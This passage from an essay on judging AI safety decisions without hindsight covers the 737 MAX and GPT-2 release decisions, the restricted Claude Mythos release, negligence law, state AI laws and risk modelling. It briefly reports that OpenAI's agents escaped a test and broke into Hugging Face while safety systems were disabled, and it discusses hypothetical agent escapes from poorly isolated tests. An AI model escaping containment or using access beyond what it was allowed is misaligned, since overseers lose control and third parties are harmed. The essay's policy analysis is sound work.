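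The estimate was also probably too low, because it was based on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA. If one pilot in ten would fail instead of one in a hundred, and the risk rises in proportion, the chance of a crash before July 2019 was about 24%.

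The FAA knew about the Lion Air crash, which was evidence about that assumption. When it happened, the type was 19 months past certification and Boeing had delivered only about 240 of the planes. The chance of such a crash so early was at most about 4% if one pilot in a hundred fails, and up to 33% if one in ten fails. The crash therefore favored the one-in-ten assumption by roughly eight to one. The ratio should be somewhat smaller, because the Lion Air crew did not have the directive.

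So there were good reasons to question the decision in December 2018, and an official could have found the main one by asking where the 99 came from. It isn't clear that any senior official asked. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. The Transportation Department's inspector general has since found that the agency's guidance on such analyses was a decade old and that it lacked quantifiable data on human factors, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

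### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write a page or more of coherent prose. About half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses of such a model, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam, but did not estimate how likely or how harmful any of them would be.

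OpenAI first released only a version 8% as large as the full model. It published a larger one in May and shared the two largest with selected partners, so that researchers could study each release before the next one. It released the full model later.

Anyone can now use far better text generators than GPT-2, which makes the caution over its release in 2019 look quaint. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, treats that release as the first use of a recurring publicity tactic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he writes that Anthropic has "played the media like a fiddle" and asks whether anyone remembers 2019.

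In its announcement, OpenAI never called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, so the charge of exaggeration fits the headlines better. OpenAI wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today" and described the policy as an experiment in how to publish such research. It also admitted that other groups could reproduce the model, which limited what a delay could achieve. Some people disagreed at the time. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release, without concluding whether OpenAI should have released the model.

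Given what OpenAI knew in February 2019, the expected benefit of waiting was small and uncertain, but so was the downside, since researchers had to wait only months and could use smaller versions in the meantime. OpenAI also avoided Sencer's error of deciding everything at once. Before each stage, it considered sensible factors such as how easily people could use the model and whether others had copied it. Like Sencer, however, it did not say in advance what finding would make it stop.

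### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's researchers were most concerned that the model could turn vulnerabilities into working attacks and link them together.

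Anthropic gave access and up to $100 million in usage credits to 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It later sold a version with guardrails to the general public, as Marcus complains. In October 2026 it expanded a program that gives approved security professionals fuller access.

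Within days, critics called Anthropic's Claude Mythos announcement exaggerated. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was responding to a claim by the security company Aisle that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, wrote that Anthropic had switched off a safeguard for a demonstration and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, cited a cybersecurity benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Anthropic's previous best model scored 66.6%. He called this solid progress but noted that outsiders could check little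 else because the model was private.

The benchmark can support either side, because a rise of 16.5 points sounds incremental but also means that the model failed half as often. Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partners, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that such reports don't establish a huge jump in the ability to find vulnerabilities.

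Tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, are more useful because the institute was not selling the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, its researchers called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. When they told the model to attack vulnerable networks and gave it access, it carried out attacks that would take human professionals days. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute later found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its forecasts, but it could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

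The critics were right that other models were not far behind, but this doesn't show that the restriction was a mistake. Anthropic had written that such capabilities would soon spread, and it restricted the model to give defenders a head start, which can be worthwhile even if it is short. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at roughly $500 billion a year. If that is about right, and an unrestricted release would have raised the cost by 0.1% for a year, the extra harm would have been $500 million. But organizations outside the program had to defend themselves without the model, and everyone else lost its ordinary uses for a while. Judged by the evidence available on April 7, the restriction looks like a sound decision, though nobody published an estimate of how many attacks it would prevent.

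The later release also does not show that the danger was invented, because Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this kind widely once it had better safeguards. A critic could reasonably object that Anthropic never specified how good the safeguards had to be, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it met its own condition or just wanted the revenue.

Marcus also suspects a commercial motive for the original warning. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he passes on a friend's remark that nobody can separate real concern from marketing without government oversight. Anthropic may well have had both motives, and a decision can be sound even if it is good publicity. The company made later checking easier by publishing cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of flaws that developers had not yet repaired. These short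 codes will let anyone confirm that it had not changed the descriptions. Regular outside review is less certain. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House called off the signing of an order that would have set up a voluntary period for developers to share models before release.

### Cases chosen for their endings

People remember the swine flu program because the flu disappeared, and the FAA's analysis because a second plane crashed. If the FAA let aircraft fly on 33 occasions, each with a 3% chance of a fatal crash, we should expect about one crash. Congress would investigate that crash, and hardly anybody would read the analyses for the other 32 occasions. Similarly, Japanese courts spent years on the Fukushima nuclear disaster, but people don't sue over a seawall that is too low if no tsunami comes.

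Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often regulators make mistakes, or whether they are usually too cautious or too reckless. The people who objected in advance are also a biased sample. Alexander and Quiggin look wise because nothing happened, while others who confidently warned about 2000 now look foolish. If the flu had returned and killed a million Americans, historians might have cited Alexander's suggestion as an example of fatal delay.

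A case history can still show that a particular fault was visible at the time. Readers can check two such faults without knowing the outcome, because the FAA's analysis contained the 99-in-100 assumption before the second crash, and Sencer's memorandum combined its two decisions before anyone knew whether the flu would return.

To find out how common such faults are, researchers would have to choose cases by the decision instead of the result. They could take every analysis of this kind the FAA made in a decade, have reviewers grade each one without knowing what happened next, and compare the predicted number of crashes with the actual number. This would be harder for AI. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, OpenAI held back a model as too dangerous for the public in 2019, and no major developer did so again until April 2026, so a sample of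 withheld models would have contained only two by then. Most of the cases would have to be decisions to release a model, and developers would need to publish the risk estimates behind them.

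## How courts judge safety decisions by what was known at the time

Courts usually see a safety decision only after someone has been hurt, but many legal rules require judges and jurors to assess the decision from the position of the person who made it.

After an AI catastrophe, developers might argue in court that a safety law was unlawful when the legislature adopted it. Victims might argue that a regulator was at fault for not acting, or that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

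Whether a law is legally valid is weak evidence of whether it was sound. If Congress overrode state AI laws, a court would have to stop enforcing a state's audit requirement even if the audits were worth many times their cost. A legislature can also pass a law that is within its powers but does no good.

The second question is hard because a failure to act, unlike the adoption of a rule, has no single date. A regulator that does nothing makes the same choice again every day, and that choice may become harder to defend as evidence arrives. When the FAA issued its emergency directive about the 737 MAX in November 2018, it did not yet have the estimate of 15 fatal crashes. It had the estimate from December 3, so keeping the planes in the air after that was a different decision from keeping them in the air in November.

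In Illinois, investigators may at least be able to find out what the state knew. Under the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly, large developers must give the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The agency and the Attorney General must also review the incident reports that developers submit. The act exempts these documents from freedom of information requests, but that exemption doesn't by itself keep them out of a lawsuit.

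A warning in the files would not prove that the agency was at fault. Suppose it has received 200 summaries, each describing several ways a model could cause harm, and one of them describes what later happened. An investigator who reads only that summary will think the danger was obvious. She should read many of the others and ask whether an official who didn't know what would happen would have picked out the one that came true.

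### Tests for public decisions

American courts already judge some decisions by public officials by what was known beforehand. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court asked whether a police officer's use of force was "objectively reasonable" given the facts that confronted him on the scene, and warned against "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". Judges who accept that standard can still disagree, as they did in *Sherrod v. Berry*, about whether later discoveries help to establish what the officer saw.

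Courts apply a similar standard to schools. A public school board must draw up an education plan for a disabled child, and the Supreme Court held in 1982 that the plan must be "reasonably calculated" to benefit the child. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, parents who challenge a plan often bring test results showing that the child made no progress under it. Courts disagree about whether to consider such results. In 1997, one federal appeals court endorsed a test that includes whether the child demonstrably benefited. That test judges a plan partly by its results, even though a child can fail to progress under an excellent plan.

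A sound AI safety rule could fairly be described as one "reasonably calculated" to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, provided the reduction is worth the burdens the rule imposes. But a child's progress is much better evidence about a school plan than a few quiet years are about an AI rule. Suppose 80% of children progress under good plans and 40% under poor ones. If the two kinds of plan are equally common, a child who makes no progress is three times as likely to have had a poor plan as a good one. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with only 1.03 for five quiet years in the earlier example.

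Contract law has a closer parallel to a written estimate of risk. In a liquidated damages clause, the parties agree in advance how much one will pay the other for breaking the contract. Someone who wants to escape the clause must show that the amount was an unreasonable estimate when the parties agreed on it. The actual loss is known by the time they are in court, and *Hindsight Evidence* reports that courts disagree here too about whether it is relevant.

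For example, a builder might agree to pay a hotel $20,000 for each day he finishes late. A day's delay would usually cost the hotel $5,000, but there is a 10% chance that it would lose a conference worth $150,000. The expected loss is $19,500, so $20,000 is a good estimate. But it will look far too low if the hotel loses the conference, and four times too high if it doesn't.

Judging an estimate by the outcome is especially misleading for catastrophic risks. If there is a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the actual harm will be either nothing or $100 billion. A legislature that correctly estimated the expected harm at $1 billion would seem badly wrong in either case. A court or a voter should therefore compare the estimate with the evidence behind it and with other estimates from the same time, rather than with the result.

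### The Hand formula

The third question, about the developer's care, has the most developed answer. A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. Kamin and Rachlinski explain that the jury must judge whether the defendant breached that duty by what the defendant should have known before the injury.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. He called the probability of an injury *P*, the size of the injury *L* and the burden of taking precautions *B*. A defendant who omits the precautions is liable if

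*B* < *P* × *L*

The right side of the formula is the expected harm. In the mock trial about the Duluth drawbridge, *B* was $100,000 a year and *L* was $1 million, so the students had to decide whether the yearly probability of a flood was above 10%. Legal treatises use the formula as their basic description of reasonable care, and model jury instructions include it too.

Hand's version of the formula works for a precaution that removes a danger completely. Most precautions only reduce it, so *P* should be the reduction in probability. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and a precaution costing $700 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, which is less than it costs, so omitting it is reasonable. Using the full 1% as *P* would give $1 billion and wrongly imply that the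 developer was negligent.

Whether a precaution is worth its cost also depends on what the developer has already done. Suppose it spends $300 million on a precaution that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents $500 million of expected harm. A second precaution at the same price would halve the remaining risk but prevent only $250 million of expected harm, so it would not be worth its cost.

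After an accident, the victim's lawyer will usually complain about a missing precaution that would have prevented it. The developer had to choose precautions without knowing which accident would happen. Suppose a model could cause a $100 billion catastrophe in 20 different ways, each with a 0.05% chance per year, and the developer could block any one of them for $60 million a year. Blocking one would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so none of the 20 precautions is worth buying. If one of the catastrophes then occurs, the lawyer can truthfully say that $60 million would have prevented a $100 billion loss.

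The formula protects the developer here if the jury uses the right probability. But a juror who thinks the chance was 0.1% instead of 0.05% will calculate that the precaution would have prevented $100 million of expected harm, and will find the developer negligent because the threshold is 0.06%. Jurors could hardly tell such small probabilities apart even without hindsight bias, and the students who judged the Duluth case after the flood had trouble with a threshold of 10%.

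Many cases would be easier because the precaution is cheap. For property damage of $1 billion, the threshold in the Illinois act, a $1 million precaution is worth taking if it lowers the probability of the damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. If every serious estimate made before the accident was a reduction of at least 1 percentage point, the jury can find that the precaution was worth taking without deciding which estimate is right.

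The formula also requires a value for human life. Treating the two Illinois thresholds, $1 billion of damage and 50 casualties, as equally bad would value each casualty at about $20 million, though lawmakers may have chosen those figures only because they are round. A jury that uses a much higher value will require more precautions, and evidence about probabilities can't show that the jury is wrong.

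The burden of a precaution, *B*, also includes more than what the developer spends. Kamin and Rachlinski note that Wexler and Schopp, who proposed splitting trials in two, worried about hindsight in lawsuits against doctors for releasing psychiatric patients who later became violent. Keeping a patient in hospital might prevent an attack, but it takes away the patient's freedom, and most such patients might never have hurt anyone. Similarly, a developer that delays a model deprives its users of whatever good the model would have done. A jury that hears from the victims of a catastrophe and from nobody who benefited from the model could easily underestimate *B*.

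### What a developer should have known

A developer can't escape liability by remaining ignorant, because the legal standard includes what it should have known. Courts can also use the Hand formula to judge whether the developer was careless not to find out.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model can help someone carry out a major cyberattack. If it can, releasing it without safeguards would cause $1 billion of expected harm. Safeguards would prevent all of that harm but cost $100 million. Given only this information, it seems reasonable for the developer to release the model without safeguards, because the overall expected harm is $50 million, half of what the safeguards would cost.

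Now suppose that a reliable test for this ability costs $2 million. A developer that runs the test has to buy the safeguards only 5% of the time, so its total expected cost is $7 million. Skipping the test raises the expected cost to society by $43 million. If the developer skips it and an attack follows, the developer can correctly say that what it knew didn't justify the safeguards, but it would still be negligent because it should have run the test.

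The same reasoning applies to an estimate that nobody checks, such as the FAA's assumption about how pilots would respond. Checking it would have been a small burden compared with the hundreds of lives at stake.

What a developer should know also changes over time. Suppose that properly isolating a dangerous test costs $1 million and that an escape by AI agents would cause $20 million of damage. Isolation is worth the money if it lowers the probability of an escape by more than five percentage points. In June 2026, a developer might have had decent grounds for thinking that isolation would lower it by only two points. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a developer would need much better grounds for that estimate. A court could therefore find that one developer acted reasonably in June and that another was negligent in September, even if they ran identical tests. This would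 not be hindsight bias, because the second developer had the July break-in as evidence when it ran its test.

The Hugging Face incident would be poor evidence of what OpenAI should have known before July, which depends on its earlier tests and any warnings from its staff. The company had disabled safety systems for the test, which was a reason to take more care with isolation.

### Later repairs and reassuring statements

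If a developer isolated its tests properly a week after an escape, a victim's lawyer might want to use that as proof that it should have done so earlier. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes such evidence. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, a defendant may make a repair because he knew all along that the precaution was necessary, or only because the accident changed his estimate of the risk. Only the first reason counts against his earlier decision, and jurors would struggle to tell which one applied.

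Courts lose little by excluding evidence of repairs made after an accident if they have other evidence of what the defendant knew, such as a memo from before the accident. The exclusion also removes a reason to delay repairs, since a developer might wait until after the trial if it expected its repairs to be used against it.

Political debates have no equivalent of Rule 407. If California tightened SB 53 after a catastrophe, supporters and opponents would probably both treat the amendment as an admission that the original law was inadequate, even if it only reflected what legislators had learned since. Starting in 2029, the Illinois agency must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the state's act. If voters took each recommendation as evidence that the people who wrote the act had made a mistake, the agency would have a reason to recommend nothing.

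Federal judges can also keep evidence about an outcome from a jury if its power to mislead outweighs its value, but they generally don't exclude it when they decide a case themselves. This practice assumes judges are better than jurors at disregarding outcomes. *Hindsight Evidence* cites an experiment that casts some doubt on that assumption. Administrative law judges considered a case in which a store had detained a Black teenager, and they were more likely to decide that the store had acted because of his race if he turned out not to have stolen anything.

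Courts face a similar problem when a company's reassuring statements prove false. Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that the company intended to deceive, manipulate or defraud them, because an honest forecast can be wrong. A failed forecast can still be some evidence of dishonesty if dishonest forecasts fail more often than honest ones.

The Illinois General Assembly adopted a comparable rule for AI. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The rule exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so the exemption doesn't protect a developer that sincerely believes an unreasonable estimate or one that publishes a defensible estimate it privately thinks is too low.

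Suppose a developer writes in 2028 that its new model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year, and the model causes one. The statement could still be true, because events with a probability of 0.1% sometimes happen, but the catastrophe makes it more likely that the estimate was bad. If the developer either gave an honest estimate of 0.1% based on the available evidence or hid an estimate of 5%, the catastrophe was 50 times as likely in the second case. An investigator should therefore look for a hidden estimate. But if she thought beforehand that only one developer in 1,000 would hide such an estimate, she should still think it about 95% likely that this one was honest.

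The exception would be less useful to a developer that said only that its model was "safe". A court can check an estimate of 0.1% against the developer's test results, but before it could check a claim of safety it would have to decide what "safe" meant, and after a catastrophe the judge might well interpret the word strictly.

### What an audit would prove in court

Illinois will require audits from 2028. California has taken a different approach in SB 813, a law about organizations that volunteer to assess AI systems. Its supporters originally wanted audits to protect developers from lawsuits, but the legislature gradually weakened that protection.

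CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the bill's successive versions. The first, from February 2025, concerned how long occupational therapists must keep their patients' records. In March 2025, legislators replaced this text with a plan for the state's Attorney General to designate private organizations that could certify AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone, certification would have been an affirmative defense, which can clear the developer of liability even if the victim's claims are true.

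The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that April that certification could become a "strategic asset" with legal and reputational benefits. The idea was that these benefits would lead developers to volunteer for outside scrutiny. But a developer that could choose among certifiers would have had a reason to choose a lenient one, and a certificate would have protected the developer even against strong evidence of carelessness.

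By May 2025 the affirmative defense had become a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In January 2026 legislators dropped the presumption too. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, and the governor approved it on September 9.

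Under the final law, an audit performed under one of its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable, and developers do not have to hire a designated auditor.

The final wording is better than either earlier version because it lets a jury give an audit as much weight as it deserves. Suppose 60% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones would commission a voluntary audit. A juror who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful should raise that to 67% when she learns that it commissioned one. The affirmative defense would in effect have required her to raise it to 100%.

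The figure depends on the audit being voluntary. Every large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor, so hiring one will not be evidence of care. Jurors will need to know what the auditor found. California's clause refers only to an audit having "been performed", not to whether the developer passed. A developer with a damning audit could in theory point out that it had been audited, though doing so would be unwise.

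An audit report could be the victim's best evidence. A companion law requires the auditor to list any deficiencies and, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably address them (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). If an auditor warned a developer in March that its tests were poorly isolated, and its agents escaped in June, the developer could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect an escape. The report might also include the estimated cost of the repair, which is *B* in the Hand formula.

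AB 1405 also requires the report to describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence and anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. After a catastrophe, a list of what nobody could test at the time could help an honest developer challenge any assumption that a competent auditor would have found the fault. Auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, which should be long enough for most lawsuits. The law does not address the liability of the companies they audit.

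Under both laws, the audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier, more ambitious draft of SB 813, from June 2026, would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and "advanced safety standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The advanced standards were to cover whether a system's level of risk was appropriate given the severity and likelihood of the potential harms, which is close to what the Hand formula measures. An audit against such a standard would have been much more useful to a jury than an audit of whether a company has the right procedures.

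The same committee describes a proposal by Anthropic to add independent reviews, which neither state requires. An outside evaluator would publish a review of a developer's latest risk report and say whether it disagreed with the developer's overall assessment of the risk level. A court would then have two estimates from before the catastrophe, one of them from outside the company. If they were similar, it would be hard to call the developer's estimate unreasonable, although an evaluator who relies on the developer for information might repeat its mistakes.

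Some companies fear that voluntary audits will become mandatory in practice. BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected in August 2026 that SB 813 risks creating an expectation that a state-designated auditor is necessary even where other methods would be better. If most large developers hire such auditors, a jury may ask why the defendant did not, and the law doesn't forbid the question. The jury should also ask what the developer did instead, because a company that spent the money on better tests may have been more careful than one that bought an audit.

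### Penalties when nobody is hurt

In negligence cases, courts judge a defendant's care by what was known beforehand, but a claim still requires an injury. If two developers omit the same cheap precaution and only one of their models causes harm, only that model's developer has to pay damages, even though the other developer's decision was equally bad.

State AI laws can also penalize a developer whose risky decision happened to cause no harm. In Illinois, large developers will have to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise in a framework will violate the state's act even if nobody is hurt. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

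New York's penalties are the same. They were originally ten times higher, but an amendment in March 2026 reduced them, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. Here too, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and private parties cannot sue under it, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*.

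These penalties are small compared with the cost of serious precautions. A $3 million penalty would not deter a developer that could save $300 million by ignoring its own framework, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and nearly $2 billion for one with $65 billion. The American penalties may still matter to a company that worries about its reputation, and several violations could add up. But for large developers, most of the financial pressure to take care must come from the fear of lawsuits after a disaster.

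The four state laws give courts little guidance on how much care is enough. The closest is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in which the legislature states that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" that is "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is in a statement of legislative intent, before the sections that impose duties, so it probably doesn't create a duty of its own. A judge could still cite it as a sign of what New York expects.

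The phrase is also ambiguous. If "scale" means only the size of the possible harm, developers must take great care over every conceivable catastrophe, however improbable, which repeats the princess's mistake about ceilings. If it means size and probability together, the standard is roughly the Hand formula. The word "foreseeable" slightly supports the second reading, since a risk with a negligible probability is hardly foreseeable in the ordinary sense.

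Most of this evidence does not exist yet. The Illinois requirements for frameworks and audits begin on January 1, 2028. California's Government Operations Agency has until that date to set criteria for the auditors it will designate, and until January 2029 to open its registry. If a catastrophe leads to a lawsuit over a decision a developer makes in 2027, the jury may have no audit under these laws to consider. It would have to rely mainly on the developer's published framework, its internal documents and the memories of witnesses who already know what happened.

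## Risk models and forecasts made before any catastrophe

A jury that considers a decision made in 2027 may have no audit to look at, but it could have a risk estimate if someone writes one down in time. Voters and later legislators could use such an estimate too. For a rule, the number they need is the expected net benefit:

*p*<sub>0</sub>*L*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> − *C*

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly probability of a catastrophe without the rule, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the size of the loss. *p*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>1</sub> are the same quantities with the rule in force. *C* is the yearly cost of the rule, including the lost benefits of delayed or withheld models.

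People who test AI models can help estimate *p*<sub>0</sub>, and so can people who study criminals and hostile states, because a model's ability to plan an attack matters only if somebody would use it. The estimate of *p*<sub>0</sub> must also account for the precautions that developers would take without the rule. If fear of lawsuits would lead them to do most of what a rule requires, the rule deserves credit only for the rest. Insurers and emergency planners can estimate *L*, since they know the losses from blackouts and epidemics. Developers know the most about *C*, though they have a motive to exaggerate it while a bill is pending.

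The probability with the rule in force is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a required safeguard would stop half of all attacks that use a model, 90% of developers comply, and a third of the stopped attackers switch to a model from another source. The rule then prevents 30% of the attacks (0.5 × 0.9 × 2/3), whereas an estimate based only on the safeguard's laboratory performance would be 50%.

Lawmakers can adopt a rule without writing down any of these probabilities. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that no major AI framework, including the EU's AI Act, defines acceptable risk in numbers. The Illinois act doesn't either, and its definition of catastrophic risk describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material".

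### Break-even analysis

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still calculate how much a rule would have to reduce it to break even. As with the Hand formula, a rule that changes only the probability of a loss breaks even when it reduces that probability by *C*/*L*, the rule's cost divided by the size of the loss. A rule that costs $200 million a year must therefore lower the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss by 0.02 percentage points to break even, or that of a $1 billion loss by 20 points.

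The table shows this threshold for four sizes of loss, and what the rule would achieve if it halved a baseline risk of 1% a year.

| Size of the loss | Reduction needed to break even | Expected harm prevented per year by halving a 1% risk | Worth $200 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 points | $5 million | No |
| $10 billion | 2 points | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion | 0.2 points | $500 million | Yes |
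| $1 trillion | 0.02 points | $5 billion | Yes |

The verdict on the rule changes when the assumed loss from a catastrophe reaches $40 billion. Two people who agree on how likely a catastrophe is and how well the rule works could still disagree about the rule because one is thinking of a bad cyberattack and the other of a pandemic.

The first row matters for the laws in Illinois and California, which both use a threshold of $1 billion in damage. Incidents that only just reach that threshold could hardly justify a $200 million rule. If the rule halved the risk, the risk without it would have to be 40% a year for the benefit to match the cost, and there would then be only an 8% chance of five years without an incident. Justifying the rule would take much larger losses, deaths, or several kinds of harm at once.

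Break-even analysis shows how precise a probability estimate has to be, though it doesn't supply the estimate. If the loss is $1 trillion and serious estimates of the reduction in risk run from 0.1 to 2 percentage points, the rule passes at every estimate, so the twentyfold disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they run from 0.001 to 0.1 points, more research is needed.

### How engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown

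Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened at the plant they are studying. They do this by breaking each accident into steps that happen often enough to be counted.

To estimate how often a nuclear reactor's core will be damaged, analysts first list initiating events, such as a burst pipe or the loss of grid power, and estimate how often each occurs. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Some paths end with the reactor safely shut down, and others end with a damaged core. The frequency of each path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of every branch along the way. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage gives the core damage frequency, usually expressed per reactor per year.

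Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100, and if both fail there is a one-in-ten chance that the crew won't restore power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage by this path is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million per year. Each number comes from something an engineer can observe, since plants do lose power and generators can be tested every month.

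The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose that in one of every 100 power cuts, the storm that brought down the lines also floods both generators. The chance that both fail rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, and the frequency of core damage rises to about one in 10,000 per year. The estimate was too low by a factor of about 100, although every number in it was accurate. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

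Operating experience can reveal an error this large, but only slowly. A fleet of 100 such reactors would accumulate 4,000 reactor-years in four decades. The chance of no meltdown in that time is 99.6% if the frequency is one in a million per reactor-year and 67% if it is one in 10,000. A clean record would therefore barely distinguish the two, while a meltdown in that time would favor the higher figure by about 80 to one.

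At least three separate accidents have caused severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They rule out an average risk of one in a million per reactor-year across all reactors. At that rate, the chance of three accidents in 30,000 reactor-years, a generous estimate for the whole history of nuclear power, would be about one in 200,000. The average is weaker evidence about any single plant, because reactors differ and engineers have learned from each accident. Still, an engineer who had reported one in a million for a typical plant would have been badly wrong, and checking her arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

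According to Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, nuclear regulators explicitly analyze the uncertainty in their estimates, require several independent layers of protection, and keep auditing the assumptions behind each safety case, rather than relying on a single number.

Aviation has a similar history. Regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in critical systems, and Levy and Perl write that no recorded crash of a commercial airliner was caused by a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. The two 737 MAX crashes are consistent with that claim only because the software did what its designers intended, and the bad estimate was of how pilots would respond. The estimated risk for one component can therefore be very accurate even when the estimate for the whole system is poor.

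### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

AI risk analysts would like to copy the nuclear method, but they have far less data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that many AI risks have no precedent, so early estimates must depend heavily on experts' judgment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgment, but can combine it with decades of records from working plants.

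The most detailed attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Most of the team's core members work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

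The probability of success comes from a chain of steps, much like a path through an event tree. For a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals steal and encrypt files and demand payment, the team estimated success without AI at 60% for breaking in, 50% for running malicious code and 70% for gaining an administrator's powers. These three steps multiply to 21%. But the ranges around the estimates are wide. With the low end of each range, the product is about 1%, and with the high end it is 73%. (All three are unlikely to be at the same end, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller.)

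Some of these inputs are little more than informed guesses. The team settled on 50% for running malicious code, with a range from 20% to 90%, after considering a survey in which about half of companies had advanced detection software, the small security staff at most such firms, and attackers' ability to try again if one technique fails. Better data may not exist, because attackers don't publish their failures and companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations.

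The team asked experts to estimate how the risk changes with AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking ability. One test has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions, and the other has 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. An expert might estimate, for example, how many more criminals would attempt ransomware if they had an AI system that could solve a particular problem. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario, which required 50 estimates from each person. The team used a Delphi study, in which the experts gave estimates, discussed each other's reasoning and then estimated again.

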